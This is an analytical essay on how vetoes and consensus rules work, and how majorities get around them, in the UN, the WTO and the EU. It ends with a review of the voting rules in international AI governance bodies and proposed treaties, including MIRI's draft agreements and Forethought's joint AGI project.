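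Russia had done the same thing in March 2024, when its veto ended the work of the panel of experts monitoring sanctions on North Korea. In both cases, the monitoring ended because it needed regular renewal, while the sanctions, which had no end date, stayed in force. Resolution 2231 protected the return of the sanctions from a Russian or Chinese veto, but it did not protect the monitoring of whether states obeyed them. The resolution could have let the panel continue for as long as the sanctions did, although Russia and China might then have refused to accept snapback.

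After the veto, the United States said it would stop trying to establish the panel and would instead seek a chair for the sanctions committee and an updated list of targets. Both steps will also be difficult because they need consensus among all fifteen Council members.

### How one WTO member disabled the appeals body

The members of the World Trade Organization went further than the drafters of snapback in limiting one state's power to block action. Under the earlier GATT system, a panel of experts ruled on trade disputes, but its report took effect only if the members adopted it by consensus, so the losing government could block the ruling.

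In 1995 WTO members reversed this rule. They adopt a ruling unless there is a consensus against it, so even the winner would have to agree to reject it. The same reversed consensus applies when the winner asks for permission to retaliate with tariffs. In practice, losing governments and their allies could no longer block rulings.

A government that lost could still appeal to the Appellate Body, which had seven members serving four-year terms. Three of them heard each case. Member governments appointed all seven by ordinary consensus, with no provision for a vote if consensus failed, so any one government could block an appointment.

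The United States began blocking all new appointments in 2017. It complained that the Appellate Body was creating obligations that governments had never accepted and was missing its deadlines. Some other governments shared parts of this criticism, but most wanted to fill the vacancies. As terms ended, the body shrank to one member in December 2019, too few to hear an appeal.

Blocking appointments also gave back to losing governments much of their old power to stop rulings. WTO members cannot adopt a panel's ruling while an appeal is pending, so a government that loses can appeal to a body with no members and leave the case unresolved. Trade lawyers call this appealing "into the void". Indonesia did this in December 2022 after losing a case about its ban on nickel ore exports, and the United States did the same the following month after losing several cases about its steel and aluminium tariffs.

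Reversed consensus may even have made blocking appointments more tempting, because governments could no longer reject a ruling they considered badly wrong and had few other ways to put pressure on the judges. Judges of the International Court of Justice stay in office until someone replaces them. Under the same rule, the United States could have kept Appellate Body members in office longer than planned by refusing to appoint anyone, but it could not have emptied the bench.

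## How do majorities act despite a veto, and can a veto be taken away?

After the United States blocked appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body until it could no longer hear appeals, the EU, China, Canada and several other members agreed in 2020 to send appeals in disputes among themselves to arbitrators. The United States could not stop them, because they did not need its consent. But the agreement does not bind the United States, so when it loses a case, it can still block the ruling by appealing to the Appellate Body, which cannot hear the appeal.

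Under most ways around a veto, the willing members can go ahead, but they cannot force the objector to take part. Sometimes the majority can bind everyone by acting under a different rule, which is more effective and more controversial.

### Uniting for Peace

When the Soviet Union ended its boycott of the Security Council in August 1950, the United States expected the Soviets to veto any further action on Korea. The Americans therefore asked the General Assembly to take over whenever the Council was deadlocked. On 3 November the Assembly adopted the Uniting for Peace resolution by 52 votes to 5, with 2 abstentions.

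Under this resolution, the Assembly can take up a threat to peace or an act of aggression if disagreement among the permanent members stops the Council from acting. It can recommend collective measures, including armed force if someone has already broken the peace. If the Assembly is not in session, either a majority of UN members or any nine members of the Council (originally seven) can call an emergency session. A permanent member cannot veto the Council's request, because it is procedural.

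The Assembly can make binding decisions only about the UN's own affairs, such as its budget and the membership of its own bodies. In April 2022, for example, it suspended Russia from the UN Human Rights Council. On other matters, it can only make recommendations to governments. In May 1951, it recommended an arms embargo against China, but a government could keep selling weapons to China without violating the Charter.

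The Assembly considered two invasions at almost the same time in November 1956, after Britain and France had vetoed draft resolutions on Egypt and the Soviet Union had vetoed one on Hungary. It called on all three countries to withdraw. Britain and France left Egypt by the end of December, largely because the United States refused to help support the pound until they did. The Soviet Union stayed in Hungary and crushed the uprising. The Assembly had used the same procedure in both cases, but no country had comparable leverage over the Soviet Union.

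In March 2022, 141 members of the UN General Assembly voted to demand that Russia leave Ukraine, with 5 against and 35 abstaining, but Russia did not comply. The Assembly later recommended a register of the damage caused by the invasion, and a group of governments set one up in 2023. Russia could not block the register, but no one can force Russia to pay the claims.

### Missions run by the Assembly

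The Assembly can also send people to a conflict if the host government agrees. It created the UN's first armed peacekeeping force in November 1956, sending about 6,000 soldiers to Egypt. Britain and France could not veto the force, but Egypt in effect could, because the force needed its consent. Egypt told the peacekeepers to leave in May 1967, and war with Israel broke out the next month.

The Soviet Union and France refused to pay for peacekeeping operations they considered illegal. In 1962 the International Court of Justice advised that the Assembly could set up a force that operated with the host country's consent and charge every member for it, but that only the Council could order coercive action. The two governments still did not pay. Under the Charter, a member two years behind on its contributions loses its Assembly vote, but in 1965 the other members decided not to enforce this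 rule.

Later Assembly missions have been smaller. In 1994 the Assembly sent observers to Guatemala to monitor human rights during peace talks. In January 1997 the UN asked the Council to add 155 military observers, and China vetoed the request because of Guatemala's ties with Taiwan. China relented ten days later, and the Assembly's civilian mission continued throughout.

After Russia and China vetoed a proposal to refer Syria to the International Criminal Court, the UN General Assembly set up a body in December 2016 to collect evidence of crimes there. The body cannot try or arrest anyone, but it has passed evidence to national prosecutors.

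A Russian veto in October 2026 ended monitoring in Western Sahara, and Gaston argues that the Assembly should now use its own powers to continue it. She notes that divisions among the permanent members have made it much harder for the Council to start missions or keep existing ones. The Assembly could probably find the votes and the money, but Morocco's consent would be harder to get, since it controls most of the territory and no longer wants the UN to deal with the dispute.

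### A debate after every veto

Since April 2022, every veto has triggered a debate in the General Assembly. Liechtenstein proposed the rule, and members adopted it without a vote. The Assembly's president must call a meeting within ten working days, unless an emergency session on the same situation is already under way. The permanent member that cast the veto may speak first but does not have to explain the veto. The Assembly debated the Western Sahara veto on 10 and 11 November 2026.

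Little evidence suggests that the debates have made permanent members more reluctant to use the veto. They vetoed about twice as many drafts in the four years after the rule as in the four years before it. The war in Gaza explains much of the increase, and members might have cast more vetoes without the rule, but an effect large enough to matter should be easier to see.

The debates have sometimes led to further action. After the United States vetoed Palestinian membership of the UN in April 2024, the Assembly voted 143 to 9 to give the Palestinian delegation most of the rights of a member, but not the right to vote.

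The rule covers only recorded vetoes, so it does not require a debate after a threatened veto or a vote against a draft that was failing anyway. A permanent member that wanted to avoid the embarrassment of a debate could therefore rely more on threats.

### Smaller groups in the EU

In the EU, at least nine governments can adopt a law among themselves through enhanced cooperation. They must first show that the Union cannot agree within a reasonable time. The other governments authorise them by qualified majority, with Parliament's consent, and must be allowed to join later. The law binds only the governments that take part. In foreign policy, however, authorising the group requires unanimity, so a single government can still block it.

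Spain and Italy blocked a common European patent because they objected to its use of only English, French and German. The other 25 members went ahead in 2011, and the Court of Justice rejected Spain and Italy's challenge. Italy joined in 2015.

Eleven countries got permission in 2013 to create a tax on financial transactions but have never agreed on one, because tax still needs unanimity within the group. A smaller group makes agreement more likely but does not remove the veto. If each government has a 95% chance of agreeing, independently of the others, nine governments will all agree 63% of the time, compared with 25% for 27. Taxes also work poorly in small groups, because traders can move their business to a country that stayed out.

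Governments used enhanced cooperation again for the €90 billion loan to Ukraine they chose in December 2025. Czechia, Hungary and Slovakia took no part and accepted no liability. But to guarantee the loan from the EU budget, all 27 governments, including those three, had to agree to change the budget rules.

If even this is too difficult, governments can act outside the EU's procedures altogether. In December 2011 Britain blocked the others from adding stricter budget rules to the EU treaties. Three months later, twenty-five governments signed a separate treaty. It would take effect once twelve euro countries had ratified it, so no single country could block it. EUalive's *Enlargement review* describes a recent proposal by Janis Emmanouilidis of the European Policy Centre for more cooperation of this kind, open to candidate countries as well.

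### Choosing another legal basis

A majority has more power if it can find a treaty article that lets it outvote the objector. In 2022, EU governments froze about €210 billion that the Russian central bank held in the EU. They did so through a foreign policy sanction that needed unanimous renewal every six months, so Hungary or Slovakia could have released the money by refusing to renew it.

On 12 December 2025 EU ministers adopted a new ban on returning the frozen assets to Russia. They used Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows emergency measures to deal with economic difficulties and requires only a qualified majority. Hungary and Slovakia voted against the ban. It does not have to be renewed every six months, so the two countries can no longer end the freeze by blocking a renewal.

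The Commission reasoned that sending so much money back to a hostile Russia would seriously damage the EU economy. Orbán called the decision the end of the rule of law in the EU. That was an exaggeration, but his legal objection had some merit. The treaty article mentions shortages of energy and other goods, whereas governments had treated the freeze as foreign policy for almost four years. They changed course in December 2025 because other governments wanted to use the assets and feared a veto, not because the freeze had new economic effects.

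In the early 1990s, EU ministers got around a British veto by using a different legal basis. Britain could veto EU laws on workers' rights but not on health and safety. The Commission proposed a 48-hour limit on the working week as a health and safety measure, and ministers adopted it by qualified majority. Britain sued, but in 1996 the European Court of Justice upheld all of the law except a provision on Sunday rest. The Court judges the choice of legal basis by a law's aim and content, so ministers cannot choose one merely because it is convenient.

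### Do these routes break the bargain?

Governments gave powers to the UN and the EU on the understanding that they could block certain decisions. If a majority can get around a veto by relabelling the decision, the veto protects governments much less than they thought, and they may be unwilling to hand over more powers. In Buchanan and Tullock's terms, a government that cannot trust the voting rule will expect higher losses from joining.

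The Soviet Union objected to Uniting for Peace on these grounds, and the procedure has since worked against the United States. The General Assembly has held an emergency session on Israel and the Palestinians on and off since 1997, and has repeatedly passed resolutions that the United States opposed.

Every member accepted these routes along with the veto. The Charter already allowed the Assembly to discuss threats to peace, and every EU government ratified a treaty containing Article 122. But that acceptance does not settle how broadly these provisions may be interpreted.

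A better reply, when true, is that the objector loses nothing it was entitled to. Spain kept its own patent system, and no Assembly recommendation has forced a permanent member to do anything. There seems to be little reason why a veto should also stop others from cooperating at their own expense.

That reply does not apply to Article 122, because the ban binds Hungary and Slovakia too. The ban did them little direct harm, since most of the frozen assets are in Belgium. They mainly lost a chance to bargain. But a future majority could use the same article for a measure that badly hurts an outvoted country. Whether this is a serious danger depends on the Court of Justice, where a government can challenge an Article 122 measure much more fully than an ordinary foreign policy decision. This partly makes up for losing its veto, if the judges are willing to rule against 25 governments.

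### How the Security Council veto protects itself

None of these routes takes the veto away. To remove it, UN members would have to amend the Charter, which they cannot do without the consent of the states that hold the veto.

Article 108 of the Charter requires two-thirds of the General Assembly to adopt an amendment and two-thirds of all UN members to ratify it, including all five permanent members. Under Article 109, two-thirds of the Assembly and any nine members of the Security Council can call a conference to review the whole Charter, so no permanent member could prevent it from meeting. But its proposals would need the same ratifications. The UN has never held such a conference.

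Members have enlarged the Council without the initial support of most permanent members. By 1963 the UN had grown from 51 members to more than 110, mostly because of decolonisation, and African and Asian states had very few of the Council's six elected seats. In December 1963 the Assembly voted 97 to 11 to amend the Charter and add four more. Of the permanent members, only China voted in favour. France and the Soviet Union voted against, and Britain and the United States abstained, but all five had ratified the amendment by the end of August 1965.

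They probably did so because refusing would have offended dozens of governments whose support the rival powers wanted. They also gave up little, since the amendment left every veto as it was and hardly raised the elected members' joint share of power. The episode shows that a permanent member may vote against a reform and later ratify it, but it is weak evidence of whether one would ratify the loss of its own veto.

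Members can also get around an entrenched veto if they are prepared to start a new institution. Under the Articles of Confederation, the first constitution of the United States, any of the thirteen states could block an amendment, and in 1782 Rhode Island blocked a national import duty. The convention of 1787 wrote a new constitution that would take effect once nine states had accepted it, and only among the states that had. Rhode Island held out until 1790, when the others were threatening to treat it as a foreign country for trade. This worked because the union could do without Rhode Island. A new UN without the United States, China and Russia could not do much of what governments want the UN for.

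### Promises to hold back

Because the Charter is so hard to amend, some governments have asked the permanent members to limit their own use of the veto. In 2015 France and Mexico proposed that the five agree not to use it in cases of mass atrocity. More than 100 states support the proposal, but France is the only permanent member among them.

A group of smaller states drew up a broader code of conduct the same year. States that sign it promise not to vote against a credible draft resolution to prevent or end genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes. More than 120 have signed, including France and Britain but not China, Russia or the United States.

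These promises are easiest to make for states that need the veto least, such as France and Britain, which have not cast one since 1989. The code also lets each signatory judge whether a draft resolution is credible, and a signatory would dispute that credibility if an ally were accused.

President Biden made a looser promise in September 2022, telling the General Assembly that Council members should use the veto only in "rare, extraordinary situations". Just over a year later, the United States began vetoing draft resolutions on Gaza. His government could have argued that the situation was extraordinary. Such a promise does little to restrain the member making it, because that member decides which situations qualify.

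### Ending unanimity by unanimous vote

The EU's founding treaties are just as hard to amend, since every member state must ratify a change. But they contain passerelle ("footbridge") clauses, which let governments move a subject to majority voting without a new treaty. One clause covers foreign policy, except military and defence matters, and a general clause covers most other subjects.

| Change | Who must agree | Can one veto-holder stop it? |
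|---|---|---|
| Calling a conference to review the UN Charter | Two-thirds of the General Assembly and any nine Council members | No |
| Amending the UN Charter | Two-thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members | Yes, by not ratifying |
| Using the EU's foreign policy passerelle | Every national leader | Yes |
| Using the EU's general passerelle | Every national leader and the European Parliament, with no objection from a national parliament within six months | Yes, and so can any national parliament |

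Emmanouilidis proposes letting a very large majority use the general clause, so that one government could no longer block its use. But this would require a treaty change, which itself needs every government's agreement.

The clauses also provide no way to restore a veto. A government that gives up its veto can get it back only if every member ratifies a treaty change, including those that have gained from outvoting it. A cautious government therefore has to consider whether it can trust future majorities as well as the present one.

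### The proposals of 2026

Orbán's defeat in April 2026 removed the most determined user of the veto, and Germany soon began campaigning to limit its use by others. In September eleven governments wrote to the EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, warning that without the ability to act, "we will have legitimacy but no strength", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *11 EU states push to curb foreign policy vetoes*. The signatories were Austria, Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Romania, Spain and Sweden.

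Most of the signatories' requests needed no change in the rules. They wanted governments to abstain constructively instead of blocking, and to stop linking foreign policy to unrelated disputes. They also asked Kallas to examine the passerelle clause. Euractiv's *Les Allemands proposent un plan à l'UE pour contourner les vetos nationaux*, based on a draft of the letter, reports that they also wanted governments to raise concerns early. The signatories accepted the existing exception for vital reasons of national policy, but wanted governments that use it to explain clearly why.

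Within weeks, two of the eleven, France and Luxembourg, each held up the renewal of the Russia sanctions until a businessman came off the list, though they had asked others not to do this. They evidently valued the concession more than their promise of good behaviour.

The eleven are also far from unanimity. They represent about 63% of the EU's population and 41% of its governments, too little even for a qualified majority. Italy and Poland did not sign, and Finland was the only one of the five members bordering Russia to do so.

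Euractiv reports that small countries see unanimity as a potential protection. Slovakia's prime minister, Robert Fico, has argued that abolishing the veto would punish governments for holding their own opinions. The benefit of unanimity is less clear for Latvia, which France and Luxembourg forced to accept the removal of two men from the sanctions list. They could not have done this by themselves under a qualified majority rule.

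On 6 October the Commission published its own plans to prepare the EU for new members. The Brussels Times' *EU sets framework for expansion, hints at tougher safeguards for new members* (2026) reports that the Commission wants to use passerelle clauses for sanctions, tax fraud and energy taxation. The Commission also suggests qualified majority voting on the intermediate steps of accession talks. Governments would keep their vetoes over opening and closing the talks as a whole, according to DTT-NET's *EU Commission picks up old idea of Germany, France, Slovenia and EP* (2026).

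The change to accession talks may be the easiest to make. The treaties require unanimity to accept an application and to approve the final accession treaty, but not for many of the steps in between. *A Europe that acts* (2026) describes how unanimity spread to these steps through a "creeping expansion", so governments could drop those vetoes without amending the treaties. A neighbour would then have fewer chances to add new demands on a country like North Macedonia, though it could still refuse to ratify the accession treaty.

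In a reply to Parliament, the European Commission (2026) argued that unanimity will be even harder to reach in a larger Union. This is right, but unanimity is already hard to reach with 27 members. If each government has a 95% chance of agreeing, as assumed earlier, growing to 30 members would lower the chance of unanimity from 25% to 21%.

National leaders discussing enlargement on 15 October defended the need to reform the EU before it expands, according to Europa Press' *Los líderes europeos defienden reformar la UE para prepararla a su ampliación* (2026). But The New Union Post's *European Council left EU enlargement without a real strategy* (2026) found no change of approach in their conclusions. Euronews' *EU Commission throws down the gauntlet to member states* (2026) reports that diplomats had already thought governments unlikely to accept less use of unanimity.

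### When governments have given up a veto

EU governments have agreed to give up vetoes several times. The largest step was the Single European Act, the treaty that extended majority voting to most of the single market from 1987. It began with a majority vote at a summit in Milan in June 1985, when the Italian prime minister, Bettino Craxi, unexpectedly asked the leaders to vote on calling a conference to revise the treaties. Calling the conference needed only a simple majority, and Britain, Denmark and Greece were outvoted seven to three. They could still have refused to ratify the resulting treaty, but all three accepted it.

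Margaret Thatcher's government agreed to give up Britain's veto in order to remove those of other governments, which were using them to protect their own industries. It wanted British firms to be able to sell freely across Europe. The treaty also kept unanimity for tax, the free movement of people and workers' rights, so Britain gave up little in the areas where it most feared being outvoted.

Governments have even used a passerelle clause. The Treaty of Amsterdam, in force from 1999, kept unanimity on asylum and borders for five years, after which ministers were to agree unanimously to start voting by majority. They did so in December 2004 for most of these subjects, but not for legal migration. Britain, Ireland and Denmark already had the right to stay out of these policies. Because the treaty had set out the switch, a government that resisted it in 2004 would have been going back on an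 agreement.

In 2009 EU governments gave up most of their vetoes on criminal law in return for an emergency brake. A government that believes a draft law would damage the basic principles of its justice system can refer it to the national leaders, which suspends the vote. If the leaders cannot agree, nine or more governments can go ahead without the objector. The objector keeps its protection but loses most of its power to hold out for concessions, because the others no longer need its consent.

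In all of these cases, governments expected to gain from other members losing their vetoes, and they kept some protection on the subjects they cared about most. The approach of new members also helped, because each additional veto made unanimous agreement harder to reach. Spain and Portugal joined weeks before governments signed the Single European Act, and ten countries joined in the year of the asylum decision.

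Enlargement may put less pressure on existing members to give up their own vetoes this time. European Western Balkans' *European Council to discuss enlargement policy reforms on 15 October* (2026) reports that France, Germany and the Netherlands worry about new members blocking policies as Orbán did. But the Commission has offered a way to suspend the voting rights of new members alone, for up to fifteen years after they join, which could calm those fears.

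The permanent members of the Security Council have much less to gain from such an exchange. The United States would like to outvote Russia on Ukraine, and Russia would like to outvote the United States on Gaza, but each would have to accept being outvoted on its own wars and those of its allies. EU governments could keep their vetoes over the most sensitive subjects and vote by majority on the rest, but the Council deals mostly with sensitive subjects, so its members have less to trade. A narrower bargain might start with matters such as ceasefire monitoring, but Russia's recent vetoes of expert panels suggest that it values its control over monitoring too.

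## Which voting rules do international AI bodies have, and which have been proposed?

In February 2026 the United States voted against the proposed members of a new UN scientific panel on artificial intelligence. The General Assembly, where no state has a veto, approved them by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in opposition. The defeat had little effect on the United States because the panel cannot issue binding orders. Governments have kept much more power to block any binding rules on AI that an international body might produce.

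### The UN panel and dialogue

In August 2025, the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and an annual meeting called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Secretary-General proposes the panel's 40 experts, and the Assembly appoints them for three years. They publish a yearly report on what researchers know about the risks and benefits of AI, but they are not allowed to prescribe policy. At the Dialogue, governments, companies and researchers discuss how to govern AI, and two co-chairs write a summary. Neither the panel nor the Dialogue deals with military uses of AI.

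The American delegation called the panel an overreach by the UN. If the Assembly had decided by consensus, the United States could have kept the panel from starting work. Governments do not vote on the co-chairs' summary, so no government can block it and none is bound by it.

### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, drew up the first binding international treaty on AI and opened it for signature in September 2024. Governments that join must make sure that public authorities' use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Each government can decide how to deal with private companies. This was a compromise with the United States, which had wanted the treaty to cover only public bodies. The treaty also lets governments exempt national security.

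The Council of Europe's 2024 AI convention needs only five ratifications to take effect, including three from Council of Europe members, so no single government could hold it up. Changing it is much harder, because an amendment takes effect only after every party has accepted it. A conference of the parties can discuss problems and make recommendations, but it cannot impose new duties. Governments can therefore join knowing that a later majority cannot add to their obligations, but any one of them can also block changes to the 2024 text, however much AI changes.

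### China's new organisation

Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 to found the World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). They included China, Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping presented the organisation as an answer to the call of the Global South. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told the same conference that every nation needs a seat at the table.

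Xinhua's reports describe the organisation's aims but not how its members will vote or whether the results will bind them. The agreement is a treaty, as Stan (2026) notes in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, so it could in principle create binding duties. Even with one vote per country, China would have a good deal of influence if other members came to depend on its money and technology. The United States has not joined, so no vote could bind it.

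### The talks on autonomous weapons

Since 2014, governments have discussed weapons that can choose and attack targets without a human decision. They do so under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus and have no fallback vote, so any one of them can block an agreement.

In 2023 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) told a group of experts to work out, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons, without deciding what kind of instrument it would be. The group's Dutch chair wrote a draft and kept revising it. By September 2025, 42 countries were ready to negotiate on the basis of that draft, and a year later more than 70 were, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW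 GGE* (2026). Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining the weapons on 5 September 2026.

The parties met in Geneva in November for a review conference that could have started treaty negotiations, as seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal shrank over the week. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but he records the changes in detail.

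| Time | What the draft asked governments to do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, but with every important phrase in square brackets, the sign that governments disagree about it |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mostly restate existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions, leaving open whether it would be binding |
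| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

A clear majority had supported the first version. Russia would not accept the word "negotiate". Løvold reports that the head of the Russian delegation said he had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations. Russia had also blocked the agenda on the first day, which it could not have done in the Security Council. The United States also pushed to weaken the text. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the result to opposition from both countries.

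The final text gives governments until 2028 to write an instrument by consensus. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), though she acknowledged that Guterres had hoped for a binding deal in 2026. The new mandate goes slightly further than the 2023 one, because governments are now supposed to write the instrument itself and not just its elements. But the instrument needs consensus, so Russia or the United States can block it in 2028 just as easily.

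Russia could have avoided new obligations without a veto by refusing to join, since a protocol to the convention binds only the states that accept it. By blocking the negotiations, it stopped the others from making rules for themselves in this forum and avoided the embarrassment of staying outside a treaty that most countries had joined. The best argument for consensus here is that a treaty without the main military powers would restrain few of the weapons that matter. That gives the majority a good reason to make concessions to Russia, but it does not justify letting Russia prevent the majority from going ahead alone.

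A majority blocked by a consensus rule can still take a treaty to the General Assembly. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on a treaty regulating the arms trade, and a few days later the Assembly adopted it by 154 votes to 3. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons would probably have the votes to do the same, judging by Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

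Other governments negotiated bans on landmines and cluster bombs outside the convention after it failed to produce them. Russia, China and the United States joined neither ban. All five EU members that border Russia have since left the landmine ban because they feared an attack by Russia, which had never accepted it. A treaty on autonomous weapons could run into the same difficulty.

### Two draft treaties against superintelligence

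The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California, expects that superintelligent AI built with present methods would kill everyone. MIRI has published two draft treaties to stop anyone from building such AI.

Both drafts would ban training an AI model with more than 10²⁴ calculations, slightly less than developers used for some leading models of 2025. An international body would supervise training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ calculations. A cluster of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take about a week to perform 10²² calculations, so the rules would apply to well-funded university laboratories as well as large companies.

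*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* (If Anyone Builds It), which accompanies a book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, would create an agency with a council of 15, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten members elected for two years. The five would have permanent seats but no veto. In November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, replaced this council with a much smaller one, consisting at first of the United States and China.

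| Decision | Earlier draft | November 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting a suspicious site at short notice | Majority of the council | Both council members |
| Appointing or removing the Director-General, who runs the technical staff | Two-thirds of the council | Both council members |
| Keeping an emergency change to the limits after thirty days | Majority of those voting, after 24 hours of seeking consensus | Both council members |
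| Allowing a supervised training run | The agency decides; no reply within thirty days counts as approval, though it can take longer if it gives notice | An American and a Chinese inspector must both approve in writing |
| Members that can block a decision alone | None | The United States and China |

Under the earlier draft, eight council members could send inspectors into an American data centre even if the United States and China both voted no. This rule would protect the rest of the world from an arrangement between the two leading AI powers, but it would also make them very unlikely to join, and the treaty would achieve little without them. For a similar reason, Scher and colleagues want their own council's voting rule to reflect "underlying geopolitical realities". They also think the agreement will be easier to adapt if few governments have to approve a change.

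### What happens if the United States and China disagree

In the November 2025 draft, the effect of a disagreement between the United States and China depends on the subject. A supervised training run cannot start if either the American or the Chinese inspector refuses to approve it. This rule applies in every member country, so a French laboratory would need the consent of both inspectors. The draft does not require either to give a reason for refusing.

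The Director-General can change certain rules immediately if waiting would create a security risk, including the limits on training, the size of chip clusters that need monitoring, and the boundaries of forbidden research. The change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it, and either member can veto it. If the members disagreed about a stricter limit, it would therefore expire after thirty days, which favors a government that wants looser limits.

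This could matter a great deal, because a fixed limit on computing becomes looser as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods have cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. At that rate, a model that needs 9 × 10²⁴ calculations now would need only 10²⁴ in two years. The draft would restrict research into better methods, which should slow this trend. But if the restrictions worked badly, the council would need to keep lowering the limit, and one member could block it from doing so.

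It is also unclear whether the thirty days are guaranteed. Another clause lets each council member veto the technical body's decisions, and the commentary confirms that this includes rapid decisions. If a member can use that veto on the first day, the Director-General has no independent emergency power against either government.

The council must also agree on who becomes Director-General. The draft gives the post a four-year term but has no procedure for resolving a disagreement over the successor. One government could keep the post empty by blocking appointments, as the United States did with seats on the WTO's Appellate Body. But removing a Director-General also requires both governments to agree, so neither could dismiss one on its own for an unwelcome decision.

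Either council member could apparently also block a short-notice inspection of its own sites. Besides inspections, Scher and colleagues propose that the United States and China keep watching each other with their own intelligence services, and that the technical body give both countries information about declared training runs.

According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft agreement, the council could confirm a violation and demand that a country give up its AI chips. The summary mentions no rule that would keep an accused council member from voting. If member states had credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence, they could impose sanctions or, as a last resort, carry out a limited cyber or military attack, without needing the council's permission for either. The council would judge afterwards whether the attack had been necessary and proportionate.

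In 1946, Baruch wanted to abolish the veto over penalties. MIRI's draft keeps the veto but lets states punish violations without a vote, so a council member could not use its veto to protect a friendly state that broke the rules. However, a small country attacked on poor evidence would have little protection, especially if the attacker sat on the council and could veto a finding against itself.

### Members without a vote

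Most countries would have to obey the agreement without any say in how it developed, which is domination in Pettit's sense. The United States and China would choose which other members could attend the council's discussions, and the two of them could amend the agreement without anyone else's consent. A member could leave after a year's notice, but during that year the council could make sure the member did not keep the means to build superintelligence. Countries that never joined would lose access to advanced AI chips.

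The council could add other countries, and Scher and colleagues deliberately leave its final membership to negotiation. Each new member would gain protection but also add a veto. If each member had a 95% chance of agreeing, as in the earlier EU example, two members would agree 90% of the time and seven only 70%.

Scher and colleagues concede that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement. They accept that it would give up the American lead in AI, that inspections could leak secrets, and that governments could misuse the monitoring to control their own citizens. They call their numerical limits guesses and warn that a secret project could defeat the agreement. They still think racing to build superintelligence would be more dangerous.

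### A joint project led by the United States

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, proposes a project in which governments would together develop artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Members would agree not to train the most advanced models outside the project.

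The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. The first five already share intelligence, and the others make essential equipment or parts for AI chips. Votes would be allocated according to shares in the project. The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other eight founders 15% between them. Countries that complied with the rules would receive 10% between them, whether or not they joined. Later members could buy the remaining 23%. Companies could also buy non-voting shares.

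Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes. These include when to release a model, which values to train it to follow, and whether a country outside the project is complying with the rules. The other members could not reach two-thirds without the United States, so it would have a veto.

Forethought's main proposal and the draft treaty in its appendix differ on what the United States would need to pass a major decision. Only the main proposal also requires two-thirds of the founders (six of nine) to agree. This difference could determine whether a decision passes, because the American share of the votes depends on who holds the rest.

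| Shares that carry votes | American share of the votes | Could the United States pass a major decision alone under the appendix? |
|---|---|---|
| The founders' 67% | 78% | Yes |
| The founders' 67% and the 23% for sale, if countries buy all of it | 58% | No |
| All shares | 52% | No |

The United States might control even the major decisions until other countries had bought enough shares, or if companies bought most of the shares for sale. The founders' condition would prevent this, because the United States would always need five partners, and any four of the others could together block it.

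The proposal also includes physical protections in case the United States ignores the voting rules. Half of the project's computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of all the founding states would have access to switches that could shut down its data centres. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted model, and six of them would have to agree to unlock it. If the founders deadlocked, the project could not release a new model, which is a fairly safe default as long as nobody else is close to building one.

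Countries outside the project would have much less protection. If the members decided a country was breaking the rules, it would lose access to AI trade. Forethought assumes the United States would not accept China in the founding group, so it leaves China out, but China could buy shares and join later. It also leaves out Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, to make China more likely to join. Forethought concedes that the founding group is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but argues that the likely alternative is control by the United States alone.

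### The Intelsat precedent

Forethought takes Intelsat as its model. The United States and other governments founded Intelsat in 1964 to run communications satellites. Each member's share of the votes depended on its investment. The United States began with about 61%, and important decisions needed a share at least 12.5 percentage points larger than the largest member's. The United States could therefore block any decision, but it needed some support from other members to pass important ones. Permanent agreements replaced these rules in 1973 and limited any member to 40% of the votes on the governing board.

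Intelsat shows that a dominant country may accept a smaller share of the votes once a project is running. Forethought similarly proposes a temporary arrangement, which members would replace within five years of developing AGI, or by 2045 if sooner. But the United States had a reason to keep Intelsat's members happy, since a telephone network is worth more when more countries use it. A government that controlled AGI might have far less need of its partners, and five years after its development could be too late for them to ask for more votes. The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and set up a rival organisation in 1971, but a rival AGI project would be much more dangerous than a second satellite network.

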